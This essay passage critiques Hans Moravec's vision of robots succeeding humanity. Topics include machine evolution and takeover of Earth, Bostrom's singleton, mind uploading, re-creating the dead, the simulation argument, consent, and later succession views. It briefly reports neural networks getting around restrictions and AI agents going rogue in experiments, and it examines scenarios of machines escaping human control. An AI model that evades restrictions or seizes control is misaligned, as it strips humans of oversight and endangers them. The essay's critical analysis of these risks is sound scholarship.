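The same pressure could operate on Earth, well before anyone abandons a colony. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to companies that let AI make the decisions, and people who resist the change to lose their positions to people who don't. They conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. If they are right, people could lose control even if all the laws in Moravec's programs worked as planned. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological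 progress. Moravec assumes it too, and a society that could halt that progress could prevent the rest of his scenario at any point before the machines escaped.

The best reply on Moravec's behalf is that machines need not evolve as animals do. Bostrom accepts that error-correcting codes and repeated checks could make copying almost perfect. A machine could then pass on its goals unchanged for millions of generations, leaving selection no variation to act on. Goodwill might also require very few resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation using all the rest of that light would lose very little by leaving Earth alone. If goodwill reduced growth by one part in a billion, selection would need about a billion generations to have the same effect as it would in 100 generations if the reduction were one percent.

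I find the second half of this reply more convincing than the first. As Bostrom notes, perfect copying does not prevent machines from changing as they learn, improve themselves or exchange parts, and a few that never cared about people could be enough to take over. It helps that goodwill would require little of the machines, but this does more to protect a memory of humanity than to protect Earth. The machines as a whole would lose little if one of them took Earth, but that one would gain a lot. Unless something stops the first machine that tries, it doesn't matter much that the rest would have left us alone.

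Bostrom thinks that only a "singleton", a single decision-making power with no outside rivals, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a world government, a dominant machine or a stable alliance. He allows that one might emerge even from a war, if machines could commit permanently to an alliance and those with the right values struck a good bargain with the winners. Moravec's policing companies are a step towards such an authority, but their power is limited to Earth, and competition resumes in space. To make his ending safe, Moravec would have to give up the free evolution that excites him.

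### Moravec in 2026

After almost two decades of public silence, Moravec agreed in April 2026 to an interview with New York magazine, published as *Hans Moravec Was Right About AI. Is He Right About the Fate of Humanity?* His wife helped arrange it, according to Handley (2026) in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*. Moravec, aged 77, was living in a retirement community in Pennsylvania. He spends most of the day in a reclining chair because of myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles, and talks to ChatGPT there about nuclear power and spaceships. According to Huxiu, he withdrew from public life because he was tired of travelling to persuade people and preferred building robots at Seegrid. He now owns a robot vacuum cleaner that he considers the first to do what he expected of one in the 1980s.

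Handley reports that Moravec thinks AI is advancing even faster than he expected, whereas in Huxiu's account it is roughly on schedule. Moravec was surprised by the method, neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the connections between brain cells. Geoffrey Hinton was developing them in the 1980s on Moravec's corridor at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec didn't take them seriously because he doubted that imitating a structure nobody understood would reproduce what it did. This view was common, and the journalist Wright (2026), who interviewed Hinton in 1983, recalls that Hinton's approach was outside the mainstream. Moravec was astonished when, almost overnight, ChatGPT seemed to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

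The surprise affects his whole plan for keeping machines obedient. He had designed the robot-run companies assuming that programmers would write an AI's motives in full detail, as they write other software. But engineers train a neural network on data and cannot write a law directly into it. Huxiu reports that Moravec no longer expects such control to work well, because these networks already get around restrictions, and that he thinks we will have to make way for them whatever we do. More evidence that control can fail came in 2026, when AI agents "went rogue in experiments", according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*.

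In the 1995 scenario, people lose control when a company goes bankrupt and nobody is left to supervise its machines. But if nobody can specify the machines' motives, control could fail while the company is still solvent and its owners are still supervising them. Perfect copying would not solve this, because it would preserve unwanted motives along with the intended ones.

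## Whether humans would survive: uploading, re-creation and the critics

When Platt called the takeover our demise, Moravec disagreed. He said that people could upload their minds into machines, that the machines would re-create those who had died, and that the robots would in any case be our children. Uploading and re-creation, if they worked, would save individual people, but having robots as children would continue only the family line.

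### The surgeon and the pushbutton

When Moravec was in high school, another student told him that no machine could ever be truly human. According to Platt, Moravec answered by imagining a person whose neurons are replaced one at a time with manufactured parts that do the same job, until no original neurons remain. If the person still behaves as before, it is hard to say when they stopped being human, because no single replacement seems important enough.

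Arguments like this can mislead, because many trivial steps may add up to a large change. A heap of sand is still a heap after losing one grain, but not after losing them all. Moravec's argument is stronger, since every neuron gets a working substitute. But it assumes that the substitute does everything the neuron did, including whatever neurons do to produce experience.

In *After Life*, Moravec described the thought experiment as an operation. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain, scans the top few millimetres and writes a program that models them. Surgeon and patient adjust the program until its signals almost match those of the tissue. The patient can then hold down a button to replace the tissue's signals to the rest of the brain with the program's, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the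 surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the old body dies and the patient wakes up in a new one.

The mathematician Roger Penrose doubted that the patient would survive this. In February 1990 he reviewed *Mind Children*, which contains the same passage, for The New York Review of Books. He argued that a patient might well fail to notice the loss of a small part of the cortex, and that as the surgeon removed more of the brain, less of the patient would be left to notice anything, so awareness could fade without the patient complaining. The pushbutton would not detect this, because if the program sends the right signals to the parts of the brain that control speech, the patient will report no difference whether or not there is one.

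Moravec told Platt that if a robot says it is conscious and seems conscious, nobody can prove otherwise. That may be true, but he also said that people could program robots to say so, which makes a robot's claim poor evidence. Penrose accepted that if consciousness is a kind of computation, we would eventually have to face something like Moravec's future. But he thought that conscious thought depends on physical processes no ordinary computer can imitate, so computers would never truly understand anything. The theorems that AI systems were proving by 2026 count against his view, but they don't show whether the philosopher John Searle is right that a computer could simulate a brain without being aware of anything. If Searle is right, everyone who had uploaded would be dead, and unconscious machines could displace the rest of us.

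### Copies

Even if an upload were conscious, it might not be the person who was uploaded. Moravec assumed that a person is a pattern and that the body and brain carrying it are "jelly". He accepted that the program could run on several machines at once, producing several versions of the same person. But two uploads that go on to lead different lives are two people, so they cannot both be the patient who entered the operating room, and neither has a better claim than the other to be that patient.

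If the surgeon instead scanned the brain without damaging it, the patient would still be alive alongside the upload, and probably would not agree that it was now all right to die. Moravec's operation avoids this situation only by destroying the brain as it goes. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* asks whether gradual replacement solves the problem or just makes the copy easier to accept.

In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, the philosopher Mark Walker argues that uploading preserves identity, even though he grants that if one upload is possible, so are billions. One way to defend this view is to compare a person to a novel, which exists in full in every printed copy. But most people would feel that they lose everything if their own copy is destroyed, even though a novel loses nothing when one copy burns.

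An essay in The New Atlantis, a journal critical of such projects, compares uploading to a voodoo priest trapping a soul in a doll. The comparison is rude but has a point, since a pattern that moves from one body to another plays much the same role as a soul. Moravec would not have minded much, since he told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways close to those of early theologians.

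Moravec himself raised the greater difficulty for uploading. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he compared an uploaded human among AIs to someone in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Unlike the AIs, the upload has to maintain a simulated body and translate everything it meets into sights and sounds. To keep up, it gives up the body, simplifies the senses and finally buys replacements for its innermost thinking. Moravec concluded that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". John Filiss quotes this admission in *Uploading*, an attack on the whole idea, as a reason to dismiss pattern-identity.

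*After Life* describes a different process with a similar result. Uploads trade and merge memories until each one remembers mostly other people's experiences. So by Moravec's own account, uploading postpones a person's disappearance but doesn't prevent it. An adult also has little in common with the baby they used to be, but people don't consider growing up a form of immortality.

### No date for the operation

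Moravec gave Platt dates for each generation of robots but not for uploading, which can save people from the takeover only if it comes first. According to Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, *Mind Children* had suggested that uploading would be possible within about fifty years, or by the late 2030s.

That now looks very early for unaided human research. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and producing a working mind would take more than a wiring diagram.

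The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect whole brain emulation soon. They thought it would probably come, if at all, in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work), though AI might speed it up. If artificial general intelligence came first, people who hoped to keep up with machines by uploading their minds would need AI to help develop the technology.

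Enthusiasm for uploading has outpaced the science. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead.

### Running the past backwards

Most people would never have had the chance to upload, including everyone who died before the technology existed. Moravec proposed re-creation for them, telling Platt that the machines could trace atomic events backward in time and rebuild our whole civilisation, "with everything and everyone in it".

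He was probably right that storage would not be the obstacle. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he allowed 10<sup>18</sup> bits for a person and their immediate surroundings. The solar system contains about 10<sup>56</sup> atoms, by his estimate, and would hold 10<sup>54</sup> bits if every hundred atoms stored one. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so there would be room for all of them 10<sup>25</sup> times over. (Simulating every atom of their bodies, as he proposed to Platt, would take far more.)

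The obstacle is finding out what to store. To calculate the past from the present, the machines would need to know the exact state of everything the past has affected. Some of that information can't be recovered, because light that Earth reflected in 1995 was 31 light years away by 2026 and nothing can catch up with it. Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from measuring every particle exactly, and small errors grow quickly, doubling about every two days in a weather calculation. Running the calculation backward is no easier than running it forward, so at that rate, retracing a single year would multiply an error by about 10<sup>55</sup>. Penrose called the idea "a total misconception" that no increase in computing power could make workable.

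Moravec had described something more modest in *Mind Children*. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's 1989 review for The New Yorker, quotes a passage in which a simulator built from a neutron star runs time forward and back and makes random choices at key points, producing "different plausible outcomes". This is easier to believe, but the simulator would produce people who could have lived, and the machines would have no way to tell which of them actually had.

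Faithful re-creation would also bring back every famine and torture chamber, along with the people in them. Moravec doesn't say why the machines should repeat these things or why the victims would be grateful. Leithauser ends by wondering how "never losing anything" would harm people.

### One original and 999 copies

Platt saw that if machines can re-create our world, ours may already be a re-creation. Moravec agreed, saying that the original happens at most once while the machines re-create it any number of times, so we are much more likely to be in a copy. For example, with one original and 999 copies, someone who cannot tell them apart has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the original.

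The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on several assumptions that Moravec didn't state. Machines that can simulate people must come to exist, and they must want to run many simulations. The simulated people must be conscious; otherwise, our own consciousness would show that we aren't simulated. Moravec expected the machines to save effort by compressing "redundant stuff that isn't important", so some people in a copy might be simulated in too little detail to be conscious. Each of us must also reason as if we were picked at random from everyone whose experiences match ours.

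Nick Bostrom published a more careful version of the argument in 2003. Let *f* be the share of civilisations like ours that become able to run such simulations, and let *N* be the average number of histories each of these simulates. If each simulated history contains about as many people as an original one, the share of people who are simulated is *fN* / (*fN* + 1). Moravec in effect sets *f* at 1 and *N* at 999 or more. But if only one civilisation in a million becomes able to run simulations and *N* is still 999, about 99.9 percent of people live in an original history.

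Bostrom therefore concluded only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach that stage, almost none of those that do are interested in simulating their ancestors, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. He thought it sensible to divide confidence roughly evenly among them. Moravec went straight to the third because his scenario already assumed that machines would survive and take an interest in us.

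Moravec's conclusion also undermines the evidence for it. He extrapolated from known physics and a century of computer prices, but in *Pigs in Cyberspace* he wrote that the present moment is most likely "a complete fabrication that never happened physically". If so, those prices may be invented too, and they are weak evidence of what machines can do in the physical world.

### Children and parents

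Moravec's third reason was that robots "will be a continuation of us", even without surgery or simulation. He told Platt that they would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes the adults extinct, and that they were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are.

The comparison to parents and children leaves out that parents usually die of age or illness, and their children don't hasten their deaths to inherit the house. Moravec's machines take over Earth because they have a use for it, while humans are still living comfortably on their pensions. Children also inherit a body and most of its desires, so even a rebellious child is likely to enjoy food and fear death. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), the political scientist Charles Rubin asks why the machines would regard a defeated competitor as a "parent" when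 "prey" would fit better. He argues that love and curiosity are human traits, so we cannot count on either to make the machines want to re-create us.

Moravec could reply that humanity will die out anyway. He told Platt that sooner or later we would face something we couldn't deal with, such as a comet, an incurable disease or an unstable Sun, and that only beings very different from us would survive it. This is a good reason to want descendants who can live away from Earth, but not to let them take Earth now. We should have hundreds of millions of years to find another way to deal with changes in the Sun. Rubin similarly argues that nothing in evolutionary theory requires a species to commit suicide.

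### Does buying a robot count as consent?

Platt asked about the rights of people who don't want these changes. "They'll get used to it!" Moravec said. He then argued that the market wouldn't force progress on anyone, since people could turn down the housecleaning robot or any of the smarter models that followed.

A person who agrees to something normally knows what it is, can refuse it, and agrees only for themselves. The robot's buyer meets none of these conditions. They buy it to clean the bathroom, and in Moravec's scenario the takeover begins years later, when a company goes bankrupt and leaves its machines in space. Refusing wouldn't help, because if 99 households in a hundred buy robots, the takeover kills the one that doesn't as well. The buyers also decide for others, since the takeover kills children who had no say.

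The later purchases are even more doubtful, because the owner may be upgrading on the advice of a robot that is itself a product. Moravec's fourth-generation robot explains to its owners why something they want isn't what they should do, "because it loves you".

Extinction can't be reversed, which weakens the objection that nobody has ever asked for everyone's consent to a new technology. People adopted cars without a vote on road deaths, but a society that regrets cars can still restrict them. Moravec also weakened his own case by telling Platt that progress "is inflicted on people", because people's purchases don't authorise something that is inflicted on them.

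Moravec described something closer to real consent at a 1993 NASA symposium, where he presented *Pigs in Cyberspace*. According to notes of the discussion, he imagined the machines offering humanity a deal in which they would take all of Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, and provide an improved artificial world for people's minds. People would know the terms, but they wouldn't really have a choice, because the machines could take what they wanted without asking. Moravec concluded that people could not remain human in such a world for long.

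### Reviewers of *Mind Children*

Platt quotes five people on Moravec, three against him and two more or less for him. Most of the criticism concerns *Mind Children*, and none of the remarks is a response to the interview, since they appear in it.

The harshest criticism comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who created the early chatbot ELIZA. Platt reports that he called the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, but doesn't say where. Weizenbaum elsewhere accused Moravec of seeking a "final solution" to the question of humanity, and defended the remark in an interview with Bernhard Pörksen around the end of the 1990s (Pörksen, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*). Weizenbaum was a Jew who had fled Nazi Germany in 1936, and he said it was no surprise that the comparison occurred to him. He thought Moravec's outlook and Nazism both degraded actual people in favour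 of a perfect new being, though he did not think Moravec was a Nazi. He also thought that describing people as replaceable machines makes their end seem bearable, as describing Jews as vermin once had.

The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who didn't want anyone killed and expected to enjoy the future himself. Weizenbaum's warning about language is harder to dismiss, because calling the body "jelly" and extinction "a continuation" makes the loss sound smaller.

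Penrose's review was milder than Platt suggests. It uses "horrific" twice, both times about the robot surgeon rather than the succession as a whole. Penrose mainly complained that Moravec mixed established science with "wild speculation" without marking the difference. Platt also quotes the reviewer Poovan Murugesan, who found the book guilty of "irresponsible optimism".

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge said that Moravec went beyond the "wildest extremes" of other technological optimists, adding that he meant it as praise. The novelist Richard Kadrey thought Moravec came across as a mixture of Dr Faustus and Mister Rogers, the gentle presenter of an American children's programme. Both comments seem to be about Moravec as much as his book.

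Other reviewers were kinder than Platt's selection implies. In a letter filed with his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), John McCarthy, Moravec's old opponent on computing power, had urged Harvard University Press to publish the book. He expected that most readers, like him, would find some of the ideas convincing and others not. Leithauser called it a "tonic book" but suspected that people would become extinct on the day they became immortal, because mortality shapes so much of what we are. He doubted, for example, that a being who could not die would get much from *Hamlet*. In a line from *Robot* that Easton quotes, Moravec later recalled many nice reviews and "an angry few" that used words like "nightmare" and "immoral". The anger puzzled Easton, since science fiction readers already knew most of these ideas.

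Very few direct responses to the *Wired* interview are on record. One is in Gwern's questions, which include whether Moravec still believes the interview's claim that robots displacing us is "the best thing we could hope for." Those words are Platt's summary of Moravec's view, though nothing Moravec says in the interview contradicts them.

### Succession since Moravec

Rubin's essay is still one of the most thorough replies to the position Moravec took in the interview, although it addresses *Mind Children*. He calls Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil "extinctionists" and repeatedly asks whom they mean by "we". He argues that if the future beings share neither our bodies nor our wants, "we" will not be travelling between the stars, and he doubts that the promise ever included, say, a Chinese peasant. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, raises the same worry about uploading and predicts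 that it would save only those who can afford it. Thelot reads the whole story as religious, with a fallen world, a catastrophe and a paradise for the chosen. That may explain its appeal, but resembling the Book of Revelation doesn't make a forecast false.

The best-known defender of succession today is probably Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no authority speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power and resources. Like Moravec, he thinks we may choose to see the machines as our offspring and be proud of them. Unlike Moravec's, his argument doesn't depend on robots, asteroids or a bankruptcy.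 He also doesn't suggest that the machines would re-create us, so pride is the main consolation he offers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. His argument does not depend on an attachment to human biology, and he would object less to mind children that did inherit those values. But he objects that nobody knows how to produce them, and that a machine built without that knowledge is far more likely to pursue goals humans would find pointless. Moravec also judged successors by what they inherit from humans, but he expected them to inherit it through their programming.
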